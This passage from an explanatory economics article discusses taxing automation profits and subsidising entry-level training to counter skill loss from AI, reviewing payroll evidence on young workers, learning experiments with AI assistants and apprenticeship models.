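# Taxing automation profits and subsidising firms that keep people learning: policy responses to skill loss from AI

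## The problem and the two instruments

Workforces can lose skill when AI takes over the tasks on which people used to learn or practise. Economists and politicians have proposed two instruments against this, a tax on the profits that firms make by automating work and a subsidy for firms that keep people doing work they learn from. The proposals differ considerably in detail, and the most formal version dates only from April 2026.

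A junior lawyer at a large firm spends the first two or three years reviewing documents, marking up contracts and writing research memos, and clients pay for those hours. The junior also learns "to spot the issue buried on page 47", as Thomson Reuters puts it, and to sense when something is wrong with a clause. These skills are much of what clients will later want from a partner. In Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026), the law professor Nik Guggenberger says junior work has always served two purposes, billing and training.

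If the firm gives the reviewing to software, the client still gets the review, probably sooner and for less, and the firm saves a salary. But juniors no longer get the practice. The firm may not notice at first, because it still employs seniors who learned the old way. The lack of skill shows some years later, when those seniors retire and their would-be successors have never read a few thousand contracts. Nick James, who heads the law faculty at Bond University in Australia, told Thomson Reuters that he expects firms to hire fewer juniors now and to find no pipeline of mid-level lawyers later.

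One contributor to Legal Futures' *What AI means for how we develop the next generation of lawyers* argues that the biggest lessons came from conversations with senior lawyers who explained why something mattered, and rarely from one more due diligence review. That may well be right once a junior has done many reviews. But juniors need jobs at the firm to have those conversations, and clients' fees for the review work paid for those jobs.

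In economics, learning by doing means gaining skill by performing tasks rather than being taught. A data scientist, for example, learns which data to distrust by working with a lot of bad data. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, take the idea from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote about it in 1962. They describe entry-level tasks, the simpler work firms give beginners, as "the curriculum" through which people gain the skill for senior work.

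### Beginners who never learn and experts who forget

For doctors who use diagnostic AI, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) distinguishes "never-skilling", where a capability never forms, from "deskilling", where an existing capability wears away. Deskilling is easier to detect because a person who once did well on an assessment now does worse on it, as *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out in a discussion of medical training. A beginner who never learned has no earlier score to compare.

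The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that flags growths on the screen. The researchers counted only procedures done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn cancerous) in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients, or the season, could explain some or all of the drop.

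That was also the only direct evidence the review's search found. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats it as a single contested study and cites it alongside a better-established case from aviation. Automation there leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

A hospital whose doctors are losing their skills has reason to act because its own patients suffer, and the remedy is simple in principle, since it can bring back some unassisted practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which a system deliberately gives people some tasks to maintain their skills and accepts a small loss of efficiency. The paper also warns that people in many fields build expertise by repeating narrow tasks, which are the ones firms are most likely to hand to AI first.

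A beginner whom no firm hired is a harder case because she has no employer now, and the firms that will need her skills in ten years do not yet know it. This is why the tax and the subsidy mainly address never-skilling, although a tax that slowed automation would also give practitioners more practice.

### Who pays for learning on the job

Whether government has reason to intervene depends on who pays for a beginner's learning and who gains from it. In the standard analysis, *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1994; first version 1962), Gary Becker distinguishes general training, useful to many employers, from specific training, which raises a worker's output mainly at the firm that provides it. A machinist trained in the army can use those general skills at a steel firm or an aircraft firm. An employee who learns how one company organises its offices has learned little that another company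 would pay for.

Becker then asks why a firm would ever provide general training. Once the machinist has his skill, rival firms will pay him what he is now worth, and the firm that trained him must match their offers. Its wage bill rises by as much as his output does, so it earns nothing on the training. A firm in a competitive market will therefore train him only if somebody else bears the cost. The machinist has good reason to bear it, because the higher wage later on goes to him. He pays by accepting a low wage while he learns. In Becker's notation,

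W₀ = MP₀′ − C

where W₀ is the wage during training, MP₀′ is the value of what the trainee could have produced by spending all his time on ordinary work, and C is the full cost of the training, lost output included. Suppose a trainee could produce $60,000 of work in a year and the training costs $15,000. The wage comes to $45,000. With specific training, by contrast, firm and worker tend to split the cost, since each of them loses something if they part.

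An employer that ignores this logic pays for training that benefits other employers. The American armed forces bore much of the cost of training pilots but then did not match civilian pay. Becker reported that well over 90% of the country's commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the military.

Reading contracts is a general skill, so by Becker's reasoning junior lawyers already pay for their own training by accepting lower salaries, and government has nothing to correct. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke note in *Beyond Becker* that the argument fits earlier centuries fairly well, when apprentices often paid fees or worked for very little until they had mastered a trade. Becker also argued that a trained worker is unlike an invention that rivals can copy, because nobody can use a skill without the consent of the person who has it. The worker therefore owns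 the return and has a motive to invest. Anyone who wants a subsidy for beginners has to explain where this reasoning fails.

### Externalities, corrective taxes and incidence

The usual explanation is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one deciding. Smoke from a factory lowers the value of a nearby house, but the factory's owner does not pay for the loss. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) gives an example of a benefit: a company's research adds to the knowledge that other companies use. When owners count only their own costs and gains, they produce too much of what harms other people and too little of what helps them.

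In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed that governments tax polluters an amount equal to the harm they do to others. Economists now call this a corrective or Pigouvian tax. If producing a tonne of steel does $10 of damage to the neighbours, a tax of $10 a tonne makes the mill's owner treat that damage as his own cost. The same logic supports a subsidy when a decision benefits people who do not pay for it, with the subsidy equal to their benefit.

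Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that government does not always need to do this, because the people involved can strike a bargain. A landlord might pay the mill to emit less smoke, and both gain if the payment is more than the mill's lost profit but less than the rise in rents. According to Helbling, such a deal requires clear property rights, low bargaining costs, and no important fact that only one side knows.

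Pairing a tax on automation with a subsidy for learning follows Pigou's pattern of taxing activities that harm others and subsidising those that benefit them. A law firm that automates contract review may leave other firms with fewer experienced lawyers to hire, a harm that does not appear in its accounts. A firm that opens a practice where beginners learn may train lawyers who later become partners at rival firms. Becker's argument casts doubt on both claims, at least where trainees can pay for their own training.

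The incidence of a tax or subsidy is who ends up poorer or richer because of it, regardless of who formally pays or receives the money. American law splits the payroll tax equally between employers and employees, but Fullerton and Metcalf (2002), in *Tax Incidence*, report the standard view that employees bear all of it, because employers pay lower wages to make up for their half. However, Benzarti (2024), in *Tax Incidence Anomalies*, has since reviewed two decades of newer studies and concluded that firms may bear most of the employer's portion.

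Tax cuts and subsidies can both fail to reach the people they were meant to help. The French government once cut the value-added tax on sit-down restaurant meals, hoping that owners, staff and diners would share the gain equally. Benzarti and Carloni found that owners kept about 55% of it, diners got about 13%, and staff and suppliers got the rest. They found no sign that the owners invested more. A payment meant to help beginners could likewise end up as profit for firms that would have hired them anyway.

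### The tax and two readings of the subsidy

An automation-profits tax falls on the profit a firm earns from tasks that machines or software do in place of workers. If a law firm takes in $1 million from automated contract review and spends $300,000 on the software, the tax applies to the remaining $700,000. Politicians more often talk about a token tax, which falls on the units of text or data that AI models process, or on their sale value. A token tax is cruder because the firm would owe it both on software that replaces a junior lawyer and on software a partner uses to develop a service that nobody offered before.

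The word "subsidy" covers two different policies in this debate. Afrouzi and colleagues mean a frontier subsidy, which they pair with an automation-profits tax at the same rate. It covers part of what firms spend on managers and technology to create and maintain frontier tasks, which are new tasks, products or services that people still perform at first. The Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom told Axios that AI may allow new business to emerge from legal needs that go unmet today. Serving those needs might be a frontier task in law, and beginners could learn on that work instead of the old contract review.

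A junior-position subsidy pays firms, directly or through a tax credit, to hire, train or retain people in entry-level jobs. According to Business Today (2026), Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, has proposed a similar tax credit for companies that retrain and keep their staff, along with a tax on the AI tokens a firm uses. The credit would be larger the longer a worker stays in employment after retraining. It covers workers of any age, so it would also reach many people who are not beginners. The AI company Anthropic's list of policy ideas that it thinks deserve study includes a grant, proposed by the think tank American Compass, that would direct public money toward on-the-job training.

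A firm could collect a frontier subsidy and staff the new work entirely with veterans, or collect a junior-position subsidy and give a beginner work that software does better, which may or may not teach her anything. Evidence for one policy is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other, and political speeches that call for "taxing AI" often involve neither. An op-ed in The American Prospect, posted on the website of the US congressman Greg Casar, proposes an AI tax to slow job loss and fund a public jobs programme. The proposal targets employment, regardless of what people learn in the jobs.

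Other proposals would spend similar revenue on people who have already lost their jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* reports that Dario Amodei sees a possible need for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Weinberg, in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, would set the money aside now and decide later how to use it, for instance on extended unemployment benefits. Public retraining is another option, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) observes that the United States already has an established system for it. A monthly payment can replace a junior lawyer's income and a course can prepare her for another trade, but neither gives her three years of practice reading contracts.

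### What has to be true

The case for the tax and the subsidy needs five premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. Learning is being lost. Automation has to take away practice that nothing else replaces. A fall in junior hiring would not settle this, since firms also hire fewer beginners in a downturn, and the juniors who remain might learn faster with AI than their predecessors did without it.

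2. Firms do not bear the full cost of the loss. A law firm that fills its partnership from its own associates will suffer for having trained none, and it has every reason to think ahead. A firm that poaches experienced lawyers from its rivals can leave the problem to them for as long as the rivals keep training.

3. Private bargains do not fix this. Becker's trainee can offer to work for less. Afrouzi and colleagues reply that one beginner's pay cut is too small to change a firm's decision about whether to automate a task, and that beginners as a group have no way to make the offer together.

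4. Government can administer the instruments. Tax officials would have to separate the profit on automated tasks from everything else a firm earns, and the people who run a subsidy would have to tell a job that exists because of the money from one that the firm would have filled regardless.

5. The skills will still be worth having. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers mistake plausible AI output for lasting capability and discover what they have lost only when something breaks. He offers no new data, though, and he leans on a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%, with models that far stronger ones have since replaced. If software can soon advise clients as well as a senior partner does, a subsidy that turns juniors into senior partners buys very little.

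## Is automation removing the work on which beginners learn?

AI could deprive beginners of practice by removing the jobs in which they get it. It could also do the work they would have learned from while they keep their jobs. A junior lawyer, for example, could hand in a marked-up contract without having worked out what was wrong with it. Economists have tracked the jobs closely since 2025, because payroll and tax records make that fairly easy, but very few people have measured how much beginners learn.

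### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using a 2024 rating of how far language models could take over or speed up each occupation's tasks. The rating is high for software developers and low for manual labourers. It is based on what AI could do, whether or not firms use it that way.

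The economists found no general loss of jobs. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations employed in November 2022, they employed 89 in June 2026, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have employed if they had kept pace with the other groups.

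Older workers show nothing comparable. The table below compares employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth, at firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could follow back to 2018. A figure of −18 means employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth.

| Age | No adjustment | Adjusted for the share of graduates in the occupation |
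|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −18 | −9 |
| 26–30 | −5 | −5 |
| 31–34 | −1 | −2 |
| 35–40 | 0 | +1 |
| 41–49 | +3 | 0 |
| 50 and over | −1 | −3 |

Only the two figures for the youngest group are statistically significant, and the adjusted one only barely. Adjusting for education halves the gap, and there are two possible explanations for this. One is that AI is replacing beginners in graduate occupations, as one would expect given that it is good at what people learn from textbooks. Adjusting for education would then hide part of AI's effect. The other is that something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, affected young graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

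The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because more were dismissed or resigned. Young workers now leave their jobs less often than in 2022, and that decline is no smaller in exposed occupations than elsewhere. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas in January 2026, Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco similarly report that fewer young people are moving directly into jobs from outside the workforce. This matters for skill loss because people who are never hired don't gain the skills that someone who lost the job after two years would keep.

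Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's published data on whether people in each occupation hand tasks over entirely to its model Claude or get help while doing the tasks themselves. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by roughly 10% for each standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread between occupations) of additional delegation. The amount of help made no clear difference at that age, and among workers over 40, more help was associated with slightly higher employment. This is about as directly as payroll data can test the claim that AI is taking over entry-level tasks.

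Most of these young people are presumably working somewhere, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss. These workers may be learning a good deal in those jobs, but not how to be lawyers or programmers. Any skill loss would therefore appear in particular occupations and could easily be missed in a general count of young people in work.

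ADP's sample also has too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, young workers' employment grew 2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, a gap that could be due to chance. Among ADP's clients, the gap was 13 points. But in professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The payroll figures are therefore probably a fair guide to offices like the law firm's, but a poor one to the whole economy.

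### What else could produce the pattern

In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a plain summary of the payroll results, the same economists say they cannot yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. Several other things happened to young office workers at about the same time.

Interest rates are the most obvious alternative explanation to AI. The US Federal Reserve began to raise them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms put off expanding, and the easiest way to save is to leave vacancies unfilled, which shuts out beginners while existing staff keep their jobs. A hiring freeze can hit young workers harder in occupations exposed to AI even if AI has no effect, because many of these occupations require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. Nearly all of a bank's 23-year-old analysts joined in the past year or two, whereas a 23-year-old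 warehouse worker may have been there since 18, so a freeze reduces the number of young analysts much sooner.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some answers to this. They found the same gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that do not require a degree, and it kept widening into 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changed the gap. However, that measure of sensitivity relies on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

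Sweden offers a better test, because its central bank first raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT was released, which makes the effects of the two easier to separate. In *Same Storm, Different Boats*, Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026) used 4.6 million job advertisements from the country's largest recruitment site. After the rate rise, advertisements in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 12% relative to the others. After ChatGPT's release they fell perhaps another 6%, which could be chance. The economists concluded that interest rates had caused most of the general decline in advertisements, although the timing points more towards ChatGPT when they use the American rating of exposure instead of their own.

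Lodefalk and colleagues then used monthly records of everyone employed in Sweden to compare occupations within the same employer in the same month, so hiring cuts across a whole employer could not produce a difference. By early 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 5.5% relative to less exposed ones. It had fallen 4.9% for people aged 26 to 30 and risen 1.3% for people over 50. Interest rates therefore seem to explain why Swedish employers advertised fewer jobs, but not why young people got fewer of the jobs in exposed occupations. Lodefalk and colleagues think AI is the cause, but they do not know which employers use it. Swedish law also protects long-serving staff, which gives employers who must cut jobs a reason to start with junior staff.

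The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI, because jobs that people can do on a laptop at home are usually also jobs in which a language model can help. Beginners learn partly by sitting near people who know more. If those people work from home, beginners learn more slowly and are worth less to the firm, which may prefer to hire somebody who needs no teaching. Lambert and Schindler tested this in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) with online professional profiles and job advertisements. They found that the link between AI and the decline in junior hiring weakens after accounting for remote work, according to Rost and Stephany's *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026).

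Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on their payroll data and got a different result. Adjusting for remote work, using a measure Lambert and Schindler supplied, reduces the gap for the youngest workers only from 18 points to 15. A gap also appears in occupations that nobody can do from home, such as bank teller. They suspect the results differ because one data set defines junior workers by role and the other by age. Neither team can rule out the other's explanation. If remote work is to blame, beginners are still losing practice, but a tax on automation would not restore it.

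Some of the fall may also be a correction after over-hiring. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, and technology firms in particular hired more people than they turned out to need. In the payroll data, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed up to mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by late 2022. The other 17 came afterwards and took relative employment well below its level in 2018 and 2019. From 2022 American tax law also stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately, which made programmers more expensive. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find much the same gap when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

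Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared the recent fall in young workers' employment with those around two earlier recessions. Using American administrative records by industry, they measured how employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries had changed relative to other industries and to workers aged 35 to 44. By the end of 2025, it had fallen by about 16%. The same calculation gives a fall of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for the recession of 2008–09. Beginners' employment in these industries evidently fell disproportionately in downturns even before firms had language models.

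In both earlier episodes, older workers in the exposed industries lost jobs too, but this time they seem not to have. The recent fall also lies outside what Meng and Chen found in periods without a recession. AI would explain rather well why young office workers have seen a recession-like fall while their older colleagues have not, but so would a long spell in which firms neither hire nor fire.

### Studies that find little or no effect

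Results from other countries differ, partly because economists count different things. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the figure at 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts are ending as well, and firms that use AI heavily do not clearly employ fewer people in total than other firms. Counting hires in France would therefore show a problem that counting employees might miss.

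In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment Among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu found no evidence of significant and widespread displacement or of reduced hiring among Americans just out of university, and most of the differences they tested between groups from 2022 to 2026 were not statistically significant, according to *L'IA était censée frapper de plein fouet les jeunes diplômés*. This challenges the payroll study, since their work covers graduates at every kind of employer. But unemployment is a poor measure of lost practice, because a law graduate who takes a job managing a shop counts as employed even though she is not reading contracts.

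*Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Facius and Iacono, 2026) applies the within-firm comparison to Norwegian registers covering the whole population from 2015 to March 2025. Its estimates for young workers are negative but small, and chance could explain them. Facius and Iacono also ran one of their methods with a false, earlier release date for ChatGPT, and for most age groups this gave a larger effect than the real date. This suggests that part of the decline found elsewhere comes from a trend that began before ChatGPT. Iacono nevertheless said in AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* that it is too early to tell, and that there are some signs in the data of harder entry into exposed occupations.

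Kauhanen and Rouvinen's *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland* also found no effect on young workers, and Lodefalk and colleagues note that this result holds even with the employer-level method they used in Sweden. Meng and Chen report that in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no particular decline for people early in their careers at workplaces that had adopted AI. In the United States, however, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that firms that adopted AI then hired juniors more slowly, while the number of senior staff hardly changed, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

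Rost and Stephany list the OECD's *Employment Outlook 2026* among the studies that find neither a distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived nor higher unemployment. They also cite Ando and colleagues, who examined online job advertisements in 110 economies for the International Monetary Fund. Advertisements for occupations exposed to AI fell after ChatGPT's release, but not significantly more for junior vacancies than for senior ones. If AI were removing mainly entry-level tasks, one would expect a larger fall in junior vacancies. Advertisements are an imperfect record of hiring, though, because a firm can post the same vacancy as before and give it to someone with five years' experience. Lodefalk and colleagues reconcile their own two results in this way.

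In Germany, Arntz and colleagues found a negative link between AI exposure and young people's employment, but it was statistically insignificant once they accounted for remote work and the recession. They regard the recession as the main cause. The effects of AI and a weak economy can be hard to separate, as Rost and Stephany's mid-2026 survey of managers at 1,435 German firms shows. Of the firms whose revenue was falling and looked set to fall further, 42% expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, compared with 28% of firms in a middling position. Firms under pressure may automate sooner, or managers who cannot afford to hire may prefer to blame AI.

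Beginners have clearly lost ground in exposed occupations in the United States, and probably in Sweden and France. AI is likely to be one of the reasons, because the American gap kept growing when the other causes should have faded, and because it is larger where AI is used to replace people. But nobody knows yet whether AI accounts for most of the gap or a small part of it. A tax based on the 19% figure would also tax automation for the effects of interest rates and remote work.

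### Do people learn less when they use AI?

A job that survives automation may teach less than it did. The clearest test is an experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran with Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 software developers, most of them junior, who regularly used the programming language Python but did not know Trio, a Python library for handling several operations at once. Each had to write two small features with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the necessary code. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

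Developers who had the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who did not. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people also need to check an AI's work. The developers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance, so they learned less and saved almost no time. Those without the assistant ran into more errors and had to work out what had gone wrong, which Shen and Tamkin think is much of the reason they learned more.

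How developers use the assistant seems to matter a great deal. Those who let it write everything, or relied on it to fix their errors, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, scored 65% or more, about as well as people without AI. But the developers chose these habits themselves, so those who asked good questions may simply be better learners. If the habit itself makes the difference, a firm could preserve much of the learning by changing how juniors use the tool, at far less cost than a tax or a subsidy.

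The experiment was small, and it tested people on one library immediately after a task of about half an hour. A developer who spends two years in a job meets the same problems repeatedly and may eventually learn what she missed at first. But today's coding agents do far more of the work than the chat assistant in the experiment did, which could make the loss larger.

One large field study found evidence that AI can instead help beginners learn. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer support agents while their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and less experienced ones gained the most. When the software failed, agents who had used it for some time still did better than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions.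 Those suggestions were based on the conversations of the company's best agents, and agents still had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it. Beginners may well learn from an AI that shows them good work and leaves them to do the job.

What beginners can learn on the job also depends on which tasks firms automate. Rost and Stephany asked the German managers they surveyed to imagine a lasting need for more capacity. They randomly assigned each manager a description of the work as either standardised, such as data maintenance and simple research, or complex, requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. For the complex work, managers were 0.54 points less willing on a five-point scale to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. The case was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that firms will automate simple tasks first and keep people for the difficult ones.

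Juniors might then start on harder work and learn faster. Rost and Stephany cite a study of American software vacancies by Westby and colleagues, which found that employers asked for more experience and more problem-solving in the junior positions that remained after ChatGPT's release. This helps beginners who already have those abilities, but others are now expected to arrive with experience and skills that people used to gain in entry-level jobs.

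### Experts who lose practice

The main field study of skill loss among people who are already skilled is still Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. After their hospitals introduced AI, doctors found growths less often in procedures done without it. All of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the fall. Once the AI was in use, the appointment date determined whether a procedure used it, which makes it less likely that doctors chose the easy cases to do unassisted. The fall also remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

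But the comparison is still between two periods that differed in more than AI. The hospitals did 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced and 1,382, with and without AI, in the three months after, and doctors who are tired or hurried miss things. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less vigilant, as drivers do when they get used to a warning signal. Their vigilance might return after a few weeks without the software, but nobody has tested this yet.

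### No one has followed a cohort to seniority

The argument for the tax and the subsidy needs evidence that people who missed entry-level work became worse senior staff, but no study has shown this. ProMarket, discussing the Swedish results, warns that slower entry-level hiring could thin the next generation's skills, but the Swedish registers record employment, not skills. Meng and Chen say their American data contain no information on training or promotion. It is also too early to know. Someone who failed to find a first job in law in 2023 is still in her twenties, and her classmates who found one will not be partners for years.

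An adequate study would record when each firm adopted AI and which tasks juniors stopped doing as a result. It would follow everyone who started in the occupation at about that time, including those who left, and compare firms that automated early with similar firms that automated late. After eight or ten years it would measure how well those who remained do senior work. It could use surgeons' complication rates, mistakes in lawyers' contracts, or a set of difficult cases marked by assessors who don't know where each person trained. These are better measures than promotions alone, because a firm short of good candidates promotes mediocre ones. People would have to do the cases both with and without AI, since a gap between the two groups that disappears when they use AI matters only if they will sometimes have to work without it.

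Economists could learn something sooner by studying past recessions. By Meng and Chen's figures, the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 shut young people out of exposed industries about as severely as the last few years have, and those who were 23 in 2009 are now about 40. If missing entry-level jobs leaves an occupation short of good senior people, those industries should show some sign of it, such as unusually high pay for people of that age who did get in, or firms promoting from younger or older cohorts to fill the gap. The comparison is imperfect because the entry-level tasks still existed when hiring recovered, and many people could start late. Finding no shortage in those cohorts would not settle the question for AI, but it would suggest that a few years of weak hiring do less lasting damage to an occupation than advocates of a subsidy fear.

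## Why firms might train too few people

A fall in junior jobs does not by itself justify a subsidy. If software reviews contracts well and clients have less need for experienced lawyers, a firm that stops training juniors may be doing what is best for everybody. Government has a reason to step in only if training would still be worth more than it costs and something prevents the firm and the beginner from agreeing to it. Economists disagree about what prevents them, and the right remedy depends on the cause.

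### A pay cut that beginners cannot afford

In Becker's account, beginners pay for general training by accepting lower wages. Suppose a law firm needs three years to train a junior, and each year the training takes up $30,000 of senior lawyers' time. Her work is worth $80,000 a year, so the firm breaks even if it pays her $50,000. She could earn $60,000 in a job that teaches her nothing, so the training costs her $10,000 a year. Once trained, she will earn $100,000 a year, $40,000 more than she otherwise would, for perhaps 30 years. She therefore takes the job without needing a subsidy.

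Now suppose software can do most of her work. The firm values that work at only $35,000 a year, because it won't pay her more than the software would cost. Teaching her still takes $30,000 worth of the seniors' time each year, so the firm breaks even at a salary of $5,000. Over three years she gives up $165,000 instead of $30,000. The training is still a good investment for her, since her later gain, discounted at 5% a year, is worth about $530,000 on the day she starts.

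But she can't live on $5,000 a year. If rent and food cost her $30,000 a year, she has to find another $75,000 over the three years. A graduate with rich parents can do that, but others would have to borrow, and a bank may refuse to lend because it cannot repossess a skill. A minimum wage blocks the bargain even for those with rich parents. If the legal minimum comes to $31,000 for a full-time year, the firm loses $78,000 on her by the end of her training. It cannot earn that back later, because any rival would pay her the full $100,000.

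She could offer to repay the firm once she is trained. Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, explained to the school's magazine, Kellogg Insight, why such offers fail. He gave the example of a famous chef who might want five million dollars to drop everything and teach a novice. No novice has that much money, and one who promised to pay later would have little reason to do so after learning everything the chef knew. A written contract only partly solves this, because a court would struggle to judge whether the chef had taught what he promised.

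If living costs are the obstacle, the government can lend the junior $75,000 and collect it from her later salary, without taxing automation. If the minimum wage is the obstacle, a loan helps only where the law lets her pay the firm for her training. Where the law forbids this, making up the firm's loss would take a pay subsidy of $26,000 a year.

The largest American law firms pay new lawyers several times the minimum wage, so they could cut starting salaries a long way before reaching any floor. If they cut junior places without first trying to cut junior pay, the blocked bargain is probably not the reason. That explanation is more plausible in jobs that start near the minimum wage, or in expensive cities where a beginner on low pay can't cover the rent.

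### Experts who sell knowledge for labour

Beginners without money have long worked in exchange for training. Garicano and Rayo (2017) model this arrangement in *Relational knowledge transfers*. The novice has no savings and can leave at any time with whatever he has learned. The expert therefore teaches him gradually, and the novice keeps working to learn more.

The expert first teaches him, for free, just enough to produce 1/e of what a fully trained person produces. The constant e is about 2.718, so this is about 37%. The number comes from a trade-off that a simple version of the model makes clear. If the interest rate is r and training lasts T years, the novice will stay without pay only if he starts at no more than e^(−rT) of full output. If he knew more than that, he would do better to leave and work for himself. A longer apprenticeship gives the expert more years of free labour, but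 from a less capable novice. Her total gain is proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

which is largest when T = 1/r. At an interest rate of 10%, training lasts ten years, even if the novice could have learned everything in two. Garicano and Rayo accordingly describe such apprenticeships as inefficiently long.

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models training when software does the simplest work. Novices who know less than the software can no longer exchange their labour for training, so they have to start at a higher level, and experts have less knowledge left to sell them. But a fully trained person who uses AI may produce much more than before, which would make the most advanced knowledge more valuable.

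Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects using the "expertise leverage ratio", which is the output of a fully trained graduate divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable as it was before AI. Even without AI, the expert would want the novice to start at 1/e of full output, so AI that produces less than that does not interfere with the training.

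Suppose a trained lawyer produces $400,000 of work a year and a novice who barely outperforms the software produces $100,000. The ratio of trained to novice output is 4, and training is safe. If better software raises the novice's output to $200,000, the ratio drops to 2 and training is at risk. If the same software also raises the trained lawyer's output to $600,000, the ratio is 3 and training is safe.

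When the ratio falls below e, training gets shorter. By the same arithmetic as before, at 10% interest it lasts about seven years when the ratio is 2 and just over two years when it is 1.25. This could be an improvement, because apprenticeships were too long to begin with, but the expert also earns less from a shorter one. When her gain no longer covers the cost of taking on a novice, she takes nobody. A ratio below e therefore puts training at risk, though some will continue.

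The model contains no externality, as Afrouzi and colleagues point out. Training survives if the expert and the novice can together gain enough from it, and nobody outside the bargain loses when it ends, so a tax on automation would have no externality to correct. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests that trainees could accept lower pay for a long period after training, or that government could offer grants or loans. He prefers better university teaching, so that graduates start above the level of the software. He also warns that society could start to lose knowledge if apprenticeships disappeared across the workforce. That loss would harm people outside the bargain, which is an argument for intervention, but his model does not include it.

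Firms could check the theory by estimating how much their trained staff produce relative to the software. The theory would look right if training disappeared mainly where trained people produce only slightly more. If firms whose trained lawyers produce ten times as much as the software also stopped hiring juniors, the cause would have to be something else.

### Novices who end up with weaker teachers

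A similar bargain can lead to too much automation across a whole economy. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies experts who can give routine work to either novices or machines. Novices who do the work pick up tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to write down, and later become experts with novices of their own. Novices start with no wealth, and their pay cannot fall below zero.

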